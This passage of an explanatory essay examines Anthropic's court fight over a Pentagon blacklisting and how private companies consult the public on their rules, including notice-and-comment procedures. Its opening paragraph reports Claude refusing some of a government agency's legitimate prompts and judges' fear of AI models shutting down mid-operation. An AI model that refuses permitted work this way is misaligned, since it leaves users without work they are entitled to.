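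The majority's strongest point concerns the model's training more than the usage policy. The two bars were only promises in a contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see what the military asked Claude to do. A refusal mid-operation would come from how the company had trained the model. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". That fear is reasonable, but Lin described a milder example from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude. It refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Claude is also not the only unpredictable model. Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block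 US Supply-Risk Label*, but the government had conceded in San Francisco that other companies' models were black boxes too.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects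 the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample for a prediction.

### What the Pentagon will now buy

Hegseth had made the Pentagon's negotiating position a general policy on 9 January 2026. His memorandum requires an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services. A supplier can still apply a usage policy to its other customers, but it must let the department use its services for anything the law allows. The policy is an instruction from the secretary, not a statute, so a later secretary could presumably withdraw it about as easily as a company can change its usage policy.

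The memorandum does not apply to civilian agencies or make it illegal to offer a product with restrictions. The Pentagon can buy from someone else. Both courts accepted this, and Lin's order expressly leaves the department free to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

The appeals court's ruling adds a more serious consequence, because the 2018 statute also lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using an excluded supplier in their work for the department. CCIA, an industry association that supported Anthropic, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. The uncertainty is real, because a software company that insists on some other restriction can't easily tell whether the Pentagon will decline its offer or exclude it as a risk.

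### Should a company decide?

Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, agrees with both of Anthropic's prohibitions and calls the designation "a brazen abuse of power", but he thinks the company should not be the one to set such limits. He calls the practice "reverse regulation", because a private firm dictates how public institutions may use a critical technology. Voters can't remove Anthropic's leaders, and nothing guarantees that the company's values will match the public's.

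A seller can answer that it is only declining to sell. Anthropic refused to supply Claude for autonomous weapons, but it never prevented the military from building them, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another product. Hegseth told the company that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Gantt accepts that Anthropic was within its legal rights. His objection would be stronger if every leading developer imposed the same restriction, because the military would then have to do without the technology or build it itself.

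The seller's answer is less convincing when the government depends on its product. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This would be a good objection to a company that added a prohibition once the military relied on its product, but Anthropic's two prohibitions had been in place from the start, and it was the Pentagon that wanted to change the terms.

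The two bars also need different defences. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A manufacturer usually knows better than its customers what its product can't safely do, and the Pentagon could test Amodei's claim. The bar on surveillance rests partly on a similar worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Amodei also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". That is a judgement about what the law ought to forbid, on which Anthropic has no special authority.

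### Limits that the company can revise

Gantt also thinks private limits are easy to undo. A new chief executive or board could quietly rewrite them, as OpenAI did when it deleted its general ban on military use in 2024. Anthropic had recently weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it considers a model too dangerous to release. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In June 2026 Anthropic also filed to go public, and Gantt expects shareholders to make costly principles harder to keep.

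Anthropic kept the two prohibitions under government pressure. It estimated that the government's measures, if they stood, would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. Its refusal to drop the prohibitions is good evidence of what its present leaders will do, but little evidence of what their successors will do.

The Pentagon had the opposite worry. Its lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A contract that neither side could amend alone would address much of this. Anthropic could not add restrictions during the contract without the Pentagon's agreement, but it would not have to give up the existing ones. The public would gain less, because the two parties could still agree to remove a restriction, and if the work was classified, nobody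 else might find out.

Enforcement is another weakness. Gantt doubts that Anthropic could monitor classified work or that a judge would stop a president from using AI in a military operation. Lin's findings support the first doubt. The provider can close a subscriber's account in minutes, but it had no practical way to tell whether a government customer was breaking the rules.

### Filling a gap in the law

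Defenders of the bans say somebody had to act because Congress had not. Suppose the law lets an agency buy commercial records of people's movements. Analysts might get through a few hundred people's records, but an AI model could study millions. An "any lawful use" clause would permit this until legislators prohibited it, whereas Anthropic's ban would apply immediately.

Gantt replies that such protection is an illusion and delays real protection. In the 1970s, the Senate's Church Committee exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and the public reaction helped produce the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. He argues that if the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, voters would have learned nothing about its plans and would have had less reason to demand a law.

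This may happen, but Gantt's example also shows the harm in waiting, since the agencies had already spied on people by the time Congress acted. Anthropic's refusal gave the question far more publicity than agreeing would have. Gantt is more convincing when he says that a company's limit should not replace a statute. Anthropic seems to agree in principle. When the government made it disable its newest models in June 2026, the company asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear".

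### A customer that can ask for changes

Unlike a ChatGPT subscriber, the Pentagon could negotiate its usage terms. It negotiated with Anthropic's chief executive for months, and most of the restrictions it disliked were removed. Anthropic could refuse to remove the rest, and neither side could change the agreement alone. This is much closer to the consent that contract law assumes than a consumer's acceptance of terms that the company can amend on its own.

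If Anthropic held to its terms after Hegseth's ultimatum, it stood to lose the Pentagon, every other federal agency and, under his later announcement, any customer that also supplied the military. If Amodei had signed by the deadline, his signature would have been weak evidence of agreement, much like the Sacramento company's decision to stay after it had paid for a year. Lin's ruling would let the Pentagon do only what any buyer can do, which is switch to another supplier. Under the appeals court's ruling, a supplier that refuses a term the Pentagon considers essential may lose its own military contracts and its place in other companies' military contracts.

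## What happened when private rule-makers consulted the people they govern?

The Pentagon could spend months bargaining with Anthropic, but a company can't negotiate individually with millions of users. It can instead publish a draft for comment, hold a vote, or survey a sample of people. Facebook, the Wikimedia Foundation, GitHub and several AI companies have tried at least one of these methods voluntarily, while American stock exchanges and Chinese shopping platforms must consult by law. Much of the evidence about the results comes from the organisations themselves, so their accounts of how carefully they listened deserve some caution.

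### Facebook's votes

After users forced Facebook to withdraw its new terms in February 2009, the company promised them a say in later changes. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos describe the procedure in *A Democracy called Facebook*. Facebook would publish a draft and take comments for thirty days. If the draft attracted 7,000 comments, users would have a week to vote on it. The result would bind Facebook only if at least 30% of the users who had logged in during the previous month voted.

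Facebook held three votes.

| Vote | Votes cast | Share of users | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | 0.32% | 74% for the new documents | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for the old documents | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.06% | 88% for the old documents | Adopted the new ones |

In 2009, 30% of Facebook's users, or about 60 million people, would have had to vote to make the result binding. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported that Facebook decided to treat the result as valid anyway. Facebook also said it would consider lowering the threshold, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*, but never lowered it. By December 2012 Facebook had more than a billion users, so the same 30% meant over 300 million votes.

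The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* reports that about 298,000 people voted in June 2012 to keep the old documents. Facebook treated the result as advisory because turnout fell below the required threshold, and it adopted the new documents. It had waived that threshold in an earlier vote, when voters agreed with it.

One of the proposals in Facebook's last user vote was to abolish voting. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, Schrage (2012), a Facebook vice president, wrote that requiring 7,000 comments to trigger a vote had encouraged "the quantity of comments over their quality", and proposed to end voting but keep a seven-day comment period. His criticism of the trigger was reasonable. Only two of the eleven drafts that needed 7,000 comments got them, and one of those did so after the privacy campaigner Max Schrems set up a website with a ready-made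 comment for users to paste. But Facebook had designed the trigger and could have replaced it without ending the votes. Users voted overwhelmingly to keep the old documents, including their right to vote, but lost that right because too few of them took part.

The threshold in effect counted everyone who did not vote as a supporter of Facebook's draft, although Facebook could reasonably say that 589,141 people who felt strongly enough to vote should not decide for a billion who didn't. A self-selected group that small may not represent the other users.

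Facebook also made voting harder than it needed to be. Users had to read two long documents, find a separate page and install an app, and they could only accept or reject the documents as a whole. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments posted around the final vote and found many complaints about poor notice. Some people found Facebook's message in a spam folder after voting closed. Schrage (2012) maintained in *Our Site Governance Vote* that the company had made substantial efforts to reach people through email and their news feeds. The comments aren't enough to determine how many people missed the vote, since those who felt badly informed had more reason to complain. But Facebook knew how to get people to vote, because its messages had measurably raised turnout in an experiment on 61 million users during the 2010 congressional elections.

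The comments may have had more effect than the votes. In June 2012, Schrage claimed in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that Facebook had processed more than 150,000 comments since 2009 and made "dozens of substantive changes in response". In December he cited new wording on how Facebook shared information with its affiliates. Engelmann and colleagues thought the comments had little or no influence on Facebook's decisions, but they studied what users wrote and did not compare the drafts with the final texts. Both accounts could be right if Facebook improved its explanations but did not change its plans.

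### Wikimedia's consultations

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, requires consultation in the amendment clause of its terms. ToS;DR's *When the service wants to make a material change to its terms* quotes the clause, which gives people at least thirty days to comment on a substantial revision and another thirty days after the foundation posts translations in at least three languages. Changes for legal or administrative reasons need only three days' notice.

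In February 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation proposed requiring anyone paid to edit its sites to disclose it. According to infoDOCKET's *A Proposed Amendment to Wikimedia Terms of Use Regarding Undisclosed Paid Editing* (2014), it planned to put the amendment to its board of trustees. During the consultation the foundation added a provision allowing each Wikimedia site to replace the disclosure rule with its own. The volunteers who run Wikimedia Commons, a library of images and other media, used this provision almost immediately. After an eight-day discussion, recorded in Wikimedia Commons' *Alternative paid contribution disclosure policy* (2014), they decided to keep the site's tradition of not requiring disclosure.

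The foundation made a larger concession than Facebook ever did. It got the rule it wanted as a default, but gave up the power to impose it on a community that disagreed.

The Wikimedia Foundation's 2023 revision of its terms of use gave volunteers less control. The foundation took comments from 21 February to 24 April on changes that included making a code of conduct part of the terms. Meta-Wiki's *Talk:Terms of use* (2023), the page where people commented, stated that "This process is not a vote." *News and notes* (2023), in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper The Signpost, reported that the executive director and general counsel approved the terms under authority delegated by the board. Volunteers could comment on the changes but not veto them, although they help choose some of the board's members.

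### GitHub's open drafts

GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, publishes its policies in the system that developers use to edit code. Anyone can see which words a draft would delete or add, and can comment on individual lines. According to *Updates to our Terms of Service and Privacy Statement now merged* (2020), the company posts most changes 24 hours before they take effect, and material changes to its main policies 30 days before. It used to allow 30 days for most documents. GitHub says that comments tended to arrive soon after posting, so the longer period delayed changes unnecessarily.

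The best-documented consultation followed a dispute over code that a researcher posted on GitHub in March 2021. The code demonstrated flaws in Microsoft's email server software that state-sponsored hackers were attacking at the time, and GitHub removed it about six hours later. Security researchers accused Microsoft of using GitHub to protect its own product. GitHub then proposed new rules on malware and asked for comments, but The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021) raised the possibility that this was "just a public charade".

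GitHub's existing policy banned "any active malware or exploits". On 29 April, vollmera (2021) posted the company's draft, which would instead have banned those "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". Developers asked what counted as harm and who would decide. One pointed out that the new wording might prohibit mimikatz, a well-known tool for testing Windows passwords, because attackers used it every day. Others worried that asking researchers to name a security contact would expose people who needed to publish anonymously.

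GitHub replied that it wanted to clarify its policy, not change it, but admitted that its attempt had "fallen short". It revised the draft twice. The final version, explained in GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), expressly permits security research tools that attackers could also use. It defines harm as technical damage such as downtime or data loss, makes the security contact optional, and tells users they can appeal removals. The security company Tenable had asked GitHub to give up any power to restrict such tools, but GitHub kept a power to disrupt attacks in progress.

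If GitHub had always meant to allow research tools, the comments changed its wording more than its intentions. But developers have to rely on the wording, and the first draft would have made it easier to remove a tool like mimikatz. The episode also shows a practical way to test whether a change is only a clarification, as claimed, which is to let users say how they understand the old and new texts before the new one takes effect.

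GitHub handled a more recent change differently. On 25 March 2026 it announced that in a month it would start training AI models on the prompts and code suggestions of individual users of Copilot, its AI coding assistant, unless they opted out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) directs people with questions to a list of answers and a discussion page, but it presents the change as settled and doesn't invite comments on a draft. Users apparently had no chance to argue that the setting should be off by default.

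### Stock exchanges and FINRA

American stock exchanges are private companies that make rules for the firms that trade on them. FINRA, a private nonprofit, makes rules for brokerage firms. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, both must file proposed rule changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises financial markets. The SEC publishes each proposal, usually takes comments for 21 days, and then decides whether the rule is consistent with the Act. FINRA often asks for comments on an earlier draft as well. If it goes ahead with the rule, it must summarise those comments in its filing and respond to the significant issues they raised.

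Comments at this early stage can stop a proposal. In December 2013 FINRA suggested collecting data on customers' accounts from every brokerage firm, so that it could use computers to look for signs of misconduct. Firms objected to the cost, and both firms and civil liberties groups warned about privacy. FINRA first promised not to collect names, addresses or tax numbers, then shelved the plan in 2015.

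In December 2020 Nasdaq proposed that most companies listed on it should have at least two directors from groups such as women and ethnic minorities, or explain why they did not. After receiving comments, Nasdaq reduced the number to one for boards of five or fewer but kept the general requirement. The SEC approved the rule in August 2021. Opponents challenged it in court, and in December 2024 the Fifth Circuit struck it down by nine votes to eight, holding that it had too little to do with the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act.

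The Act also lets an exchange's clarifications take effect immediately if the exchange files them as interpretations of an existing rule. But the exchange still has to publish the text, and the SEC can suspend the change within sixty days and review it fully. No agency has a similar power over OpenAI's clarifications.

Taking part in this system takes time and money, which suits large firms better than ordinary investors. A brokerage firm facing a new reporting duty can pay lawyers to write a detailed comment, while a customer with a small pension account probably won't hear about the proposal. The commenters who influence the rules may therefore be mostly the businesses that must follow them.

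### China's consultation law

Since January 2019, Article 34 of China's E-Commerce Law has required online trading platforms to seek public comments before they change their service agreements or trading rules. A platform must ask for comments prominently on its homepage, take reasonable steps to let people respond fully and in time, and publish the changes at least seven days before they take effect. It must not stop a merchant who rejects the changes from leaving.

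The law seems to have produced consultations with little influence. In the presentation *The online business platform as rule maker and rule enforcer*, Xue reports that the comment procedure "has become mere formality" and that platforms still change their rules frequently and arbitrarily. Xue directs a research centre on e-commerce law at Peking University and is well placed to judge, but doesn't count how often platforms adopted or rejected comments. Xue also finds that platforms fully comply with the duty to publish their rules, which is easier to check from outside than whether a company took an objection seriously.

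China tried to close this gap with the *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), measures on platform rules issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Cyberspace Administration of China and in force since 1 February 2026. A platform must honestly compile the comments it receives, adopt the reasonable ones and have good reasons for rejecting the rest. It must keep the records for at least three years so that officials can inspect them. The notice period rises to fifteen days for rules that affect a huge number of users, contain many revisions or concern important rights.

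The measures also protect people who ignore the consultation. A platform can't make agreement the default option for new rules that add to users' obligations or reduce their rights. Someone who leaves over a change is entitled to a refund under the old rules. A platform also can't change its rules to reduce paying members' benefits during the period they have paid for. With a similar law for AI providers, the ChatGPT subscriber in Madrid might not have had to argue about twenty unused days.

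It is too early to know whether platforms now pay more attention to comments. They don't have to publish their reasons for rejecting a comment, so the person who made it may never learn them. The fines are also small for a large company. A platform risks up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) in a serious case if it fails to consult at all, but generally no more than 100,000 yuan if it consults and then ignores reasonable comments.

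In July 2026 China's market regulator and Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment to the E-Commerce Law, *中华人民共和国电子商务法（修正草案征求意见稿）* (2026). It would allow fines of up to 5% of a company's annual turnover for the most serious breaches of several articles, but Article 34 is not among them and its wording would stay the same.

Both the law and the measures apply to platforms where people trade with one another. They don't cover a chatbot that only answers questions, but they might cover an AI assistant that lets merchants display goods and take orders.

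### What AI companies have asked the public

OpenAI has a form that users can fill in to request changes to its usage policy, for example when a rule obstructs legitimate work, but it does not use the form to consult them on changes it plans to make. The larger public consultations at OpenAI and Anthropic have been about how models should behave, and only indirectly about what users may do.

Anthropic ran an early consultation in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They recruited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population in age, sex, income and region, and screened them for some familiarity with AI. The participants submitted 1,127 statements proposing principles for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's suggestions. The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, combined similar ones, and turned those with broad support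 into a "public constitution". About half of its ideas overlapped with the principles Anthropic was using at the time.

Anthropic trained one small model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The two scored about equally on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. But Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution for Claude. In 2024 it added one principle from it, on respecting the rights of disabled people, and in January 2026 it replaced its whole list of principles with a new text.

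In 2025, OpenAI compared public opinion with its Model Spec, which was already in use. It asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank alternative answers to difficult prompts and explain their choices, then checked whether the Model Spec would have favoured the same answers. The public's rankings and the Model Spec mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI's staff drew up possible amendments, adopted some and postponed or rejected others. One rejected amendment would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI considered too risky.

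That decision is defensible, since participants judging one answer at a time might not think about a campaign sending millions of such messages. It also shows that OpenAI was in charge. The company chose the participants, wrote the prompts, interpreted the disagreements and decided which ones mattered. Anthropic had similar control, except that its participants could propose principles in their own words.

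A company that recruits a sample avoids Facebook's problem of hearing mainly from people angry enough to vote. A thousand well-chosen people can represent public opinion better than 600,000 volunteers. But people in a sample may never use the product or look at the final text, so they are unlikely to notice if the company ignores their views. GitHub's commenters were not representative, but they read each new draft and complained again.

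Neither exercise would have helped the Ohio developer. Participants could say how a model should answer a question about elections or medicine, but neither company asked them whether users should be allowed to score a rival model's answers, or how much notice users should get before a new prohibition takes effect.

### When consultation changed the rules

The table includes only cases with a reasonably clear record of what happened to the text.

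| Case | Who took part | What changed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2012 | Any user | Some wording; nothing as a result of the votes | Facebook |
| Wikimedia, 2014 | Mainly volunteer editors | Each site could replace the disclosure rule | The foundation, then each site |
| GitHub, 2021 | Mainly developers and security researchers | Research tools expressly allowed; "harm" defined | GitHub |
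| FINRA, 2013 to 2015 | Brokerage firms and civil liberties groups, among others | Plan narrowed, then shelved | FINRA |
| Nasdaq, 2020 to 2021 | Companies, investors and campaigners | Easier target for small boards | The SEC, then a court |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 selected Americans | One principle, adopted in 2024 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 selected people | Some passages of the Model Spec | OpenAI |

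Far fewer people commented on GitHub's draft than voted on Facebook's, but the commenters had more effect. They could point to a phrase, explain which tool it would ban and suggest different wording, while Facebook's voters could only say yes or no to two whole documents. GitHub could also accept most of the commenters' suggestions without giving up anything it wanted.

Commenters had more influence when the organisation needed them. Wikipedia depends on unpaid editors, and several developers warned GitHub that they would move their projects elsewhere. Facebook's users also supplied the content that made the site valuable, but few of them could leave without losing touch with friends who stayed. The subject of the rules mattered too. GitHub opened its malware policy to line-by-line criticism but announced its plan to collect training data as already decided, and Facebook went ahead with its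 data policies after users had voted against them twice. This fits Taylor's finding that companies seldom give way on terms that directly affect their revenue, though these few cases can't prove it.

A legal duty to consult helped only where someone outside the company could check the result. FINRA must answer significant comments in a filing that the SEC reviews. Chinese platforms, however, could for years satisfy Article 34 by posting a request for comments and then doing what they had planned. The new records requirement gives Chinese officials something they can inspect.

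In these cases, only the volunteers at Wikimedia Commons made the final decision themselves. The Wikimedia Foundation could allow this because one site's rule on paid editing has little effect on the others. An AI provider could let a university or company set its own rules on topics such as fictional violence, but not on malware, which would harm people outside the organization.

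## Should changes to AI usage policies go through notice and comment?

Facebook and GitHub consulted their users voluntarily, but the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires American federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and give reasons with the final text. This procedure is called notice and comment. No American law requires an AI provider to follow it before changing a usage policy. The case for doing so is strongest for planned changes that restrict lawful uses or affect people outside the contract, and weakest for emergency changes.

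### How agencies make rules

Under Section 553 of the Act, an agency starts by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must describe the proposed rule and the legal authority for it (Congressional Research Service, 2016), so people can work out how the rule would affect them or argue that the agency has no power to make it. An AI provider could easily publish a draft. It could also cite its amendment clause as its authority, but the company wrote that clause itself and put few limits in it.

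Under the Administrative Procedure Act, anyone may submit written "data, views, or arguments" on a proposed rule, and the agency must consider them. According to Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, courts have long read the Act as also requiring agencies to disclose the "critical factual material" behind a proposal, since people can't usefully criticise evidence they haven't seen. Anthropic did something similar in 2026, when it published a report on misuse of Claude in September and cited it a month later to explain its new usage policy. But the policy was final by then, so readers who doubted the evidence could not change the text.

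The agency publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. These statements can run to hundreds of pages because courts expect agencies to answer significant comments. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish summaries that give some of their reasons, but they don't respond to objections one by one.

A new agency rule normally takes effect at least thirty days after publication, which gives people time to prepare. The agency can skip the wait if the rule relaxes a restriction. OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed at least thirty days before their November 2026 policies took effect.

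An agency may also skip notice and comment if it has good cause. The Department of Transportation's *Good Cause To Waive Notice and Comment* quotes the test, which is whether the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must state this finding and its reasons in the rule. A provider could adopt the same exception for dangerous misuse, along with the duty to explain why it was needed.

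Finally, people harmed by the rule can ask a court to review it. In 1981 the federal road safety agency cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that the agency had acted arbitrarily, partly because it never explained why it hadn't required airbags instead. American users have no similar remedy against an AI provider. A court may decide whether a new usage rule binds them, but it won't usually ask whether the provider considered alternatives.

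The Act's exemptions would matter a great deal if a provider copied it word for word. Agencies don't have to take comments on interpretive rules, which explain what an existing rule means, so a provider could avoid comments by calling a change a clarification, as providers often do already. Section 553, as published by Counsel Stack, also exempts matters relating to public contracts. That exemption, or the one for military functions, probably covers Hegseth's instruction to put an "any lawful use" provision in the Pentagon's AI contracts.

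A provider might reasonably ask why it should consult the public about its contracts when the government doesn't have to consult anyone about its own. One answer is that voters can remove the government. Another is that a usage policy for millions of people is more like a regulation than a contract to buy software.

### The case for asking first

A provider knows more than its users about misuse but less about the lawful work that a new rule might stop. The psychologists in Davidson and colleagues' study, for example, could have told Anthropic that a rule against deception might also prohibit approved experiments. Publishing a draft lets people raise such problems before they lose access.

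TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter urging the FTC to take comments on a planned statement about AI, collects similar testimony from government. A former Federal Reserve official, for instance, thought it wrong to issue guidance without comments because "nobody is that smart". The letter's main example is weaker. When critics complained in 2023 that draft merger guidelines relied on old court cases, the FTC and the Justice Department added several recent ones, which strengthened the agencies' argument without necessarily changing their policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of how comments bring evidence to regulators, also reports that earlier research on commenters' influence produced competing findings.

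Having to give reasons can improve a rule even if the comments are poor. If OpenAI had needed to justify its ban on scoring answers for substitute models, it would have had to say whether it was worried about safety or competition. Commenters could then have asked why the ban covered hobby models. When the FTC had only two commissioners, both from the same party, TechFreedom argued that comments could partly replace dissenting commissioners, who force a majority to explain itself. Comments might also do this for AI providers, since users have no representative on their policy teams.

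A draft also gives people more time to prepare. If the Sacramento company's provider had proposed its ban on campaign letters in April, the company could have started testing other models two months before the final notice in June. Publishing a draft also makes it harder to remove a rule quietly. Under notice and comment, OpenAI would have had to show readers the words it meant to delete before it removed its military ban.

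Taking comments might also help the provider in court. TechFreedom cites a 2010 ruling in which a federal appeals court gave the FTC's interpretation more weight partly because the agency had voluntarily taken comments. A careful consultation might similarly help persuade a judge that a provider had used its amendment clause in good faith, though the provider couldn't count on it.

### The case against, and some replies

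The most obvious objection is delay. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that agencies' "sluggish rulemaking process" won't keep up with AI, and a company may need to ban a new kind of fraud within a day of finding it. The good-cause exception lets urgent rules skip notice and comment, but rule-makers may use it too freely. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that they had issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal. An AI provider would have even more freedom, because nobody could overrule its claim of urgency. The provider could limit overuse by making every emergency rule expire after, say, ninety days unless it had taken comments and confirmed the rule.

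Drafts might also show abusers where the limits lie. Usage policies already omit details that would make this a serious problem, such as how many suspicious requests trigger a ban, and drafts can omit them too. The prohibition itself becomes public once it takes effect, so a draft reveals it only a few weeks earlier. If people would rush to cause harm in those weeks, the provider has good cause to skip the draft.

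Organised groups could dominate the comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* notes that regulated companies gain influence because they are often best placed to supply the technical expertise regulators depend on. In a consultation on a usage policy, the provider would hold most of the technical evidence, but its largest customers could still afford lawyers to argue for the rules they wanted.

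Somebody could also flood the consultation with fake comments. The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. AI models make this easier because they can word each comment differently. A provider shouldn't treat comments as votes, and should answer each argument once, no matter how many comments repeat it.

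Notice and comment delays good changes as well as bad ones. Anthropic's users complained that its old ban on lobbying obstructed policy research, and a two-month consultation would have kept the ban in place that much longer. But many revisions are not urgent. Anthropic says it updates its usage policy each year, so it could publish a draft in August, adopt the final text in October and still apply it in November.

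A harder objection to answer is that companies would avoid the procedure by writing fewer rules. A provider that had to consult on every new prohibition might leave its policy vague and train its model to refuse more requests instead. Users would then know less about the rules than they do now. A light procedure reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. The provider would also have to announce important changes in what its models refuse, which are harder to describe than changes to a written policy.

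The cost of notice and comment would be trivial for OpenAI but could burden a company with five employees. Exempting companies below a certain size would solve most of this problem. AI can also help sort comments, although commenters may reasonably want to know whether a person read what they wrote. Ascher's organisation has already asked a federal agency to disclose whether it used AI in making a rule.

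Last, a provider could collect comments and ignore them, as Facebook and many Chinese platforms did. It could partly bind itself by promising in its terms to publish the comments and answer the significant ones. If it broke that promise, users might have a claim for breach of contract, and the FTC might treat the promise as deceptive. This would make the company reply, but would not ensure that its replies were good.

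*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) objects that "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship". It argues that the public should have a real part in writing the rules for AI models, through binding law and ways to contest companies' decisions. This is correct about authority, because inviting comments doesn't give a company the right to make rules. But a company that already makes rules, whether or not it has that right, will probably make fewer harmful mistakes if it listens to the people its rules affect.

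### Marked-up texts, reasons and grace periods

A provider that doesn't want to take comments could still show users exactly what has changed, but few companies promise to. *Sneak in Contracts* (Becher and Benoliel, 2021) examined 500 sign-up contracts from popular American websites. A review on Jotwell reports that 479 of them had amendment clauses. Only 5% or 6% of these promised to tell consumers that the terms had changed, and none promised to tell them what the change was.

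Anthropic links to the previous version at the top of its usage policy, so readers can compare the two. Rijo compared the versions and found that the company could now act when it suspected a violation. A marked-up text, which software can produce in seconds, would have shown every user this change. A marked-up text with a short statement of reasons would give users much of what they get from a consultation, except the chance to change the rule.

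Becher and Benoliel would rather increase transparency than require consent, which they think would cost too much. In the Jotwell review, the law professor Hila Keren objects that transparency won't help consumers much once companies have taken away their right to sue as a group. Her objection is a good reason to require consent for a class action waiver, but it is less persuasive for a usage rule, because a user who knows about the rule can at least comply with it or leave.

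A grace period lets existing users stay under the old rule for a while. The Sacramento company could have kept writing campaign letters until its prepaid year ended, while new customers accepted the ban from the start. This protects people who made plans under the old rule and puts little burden on the provider if the use is lawful and fairly harmless, but it would make no sense for malware.

### Change approval boards

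In *Empty Promises*, Bar-Gill and Davis argue that consumers' assent, judges and companies' concern for their reputations all fail to prevent bad amendments. They propose adding a third party, a change approval board, to each consumer contract, so that the company would need the board's agreement to amend it. Several boards would compete, each with its own policy on which changes to accept, and consumers could choose between them.

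Suppose an AI provider offered the Sacramento company two contracts. Under the first, which costs $200 a month, a board approves any lawful change made with thirty days' notice. Under the second, which costs $215, a board rejects new bans on lawful uses during a period the customer has paid for. The company would probably pay the extra $15, while a casual user might take the cheaper contract. Customers who wanted stable terms could buy them, and the provider would know in advance which changes it could make.

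However, people who don't read terms may not compare boards either. And if providers chose and paid the boards, lenient boards would get more business. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis to please the banks that paid for their ratings.

Competing boards also work poorly for rules that protect other people. If one board accepted a ban on malware and another rejected it, criminals would choose the contract that used the second board. The proposal is more useful for changes to prices, refunds or arbitration, where one customer can keep the old term without endangering anyone else.

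### Van Loo's rules for platforms

Appeals, unlike notice and comment, deal with how a company applies a rule to a particular person. Van Loo (2020) argues in *Federal Rules of Platform Procedure* that Congress should require large platforms to settle disputes fairly, as it already requires of some other businesses. Credit card companies, for example, have to investigate disputed charges by a deadline, and they remain very profitable.

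Van Loo borrows a three-part test that the Supreme Court uses to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. The test weighs how much the person could lose, how likely a mistake is and how much that risk would fall with more procedure, and what the added procedure would cost. If a provider cuts off a free account that someone uses twice a month, an email giving the reason and a simple appeal form might be enough. A company whose product runs on the model has much more to lose, so it should normally get a warning and a chance to reply before the provider cuts it off.

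Under Van Loo's proposals, platforms could still act immediately against dangerous conduct, and smaller platforms would have lighter duties or none. Large platforms would pay for an independent appeals body but would not choose its judges or set its budget. They would also have to publish some decisions with names removed. The appeals body could decide whether the word "compete" in OpenAI's terms covered the Ohio developer's hobby model before November, and the next user with the same problem could cite that decision.

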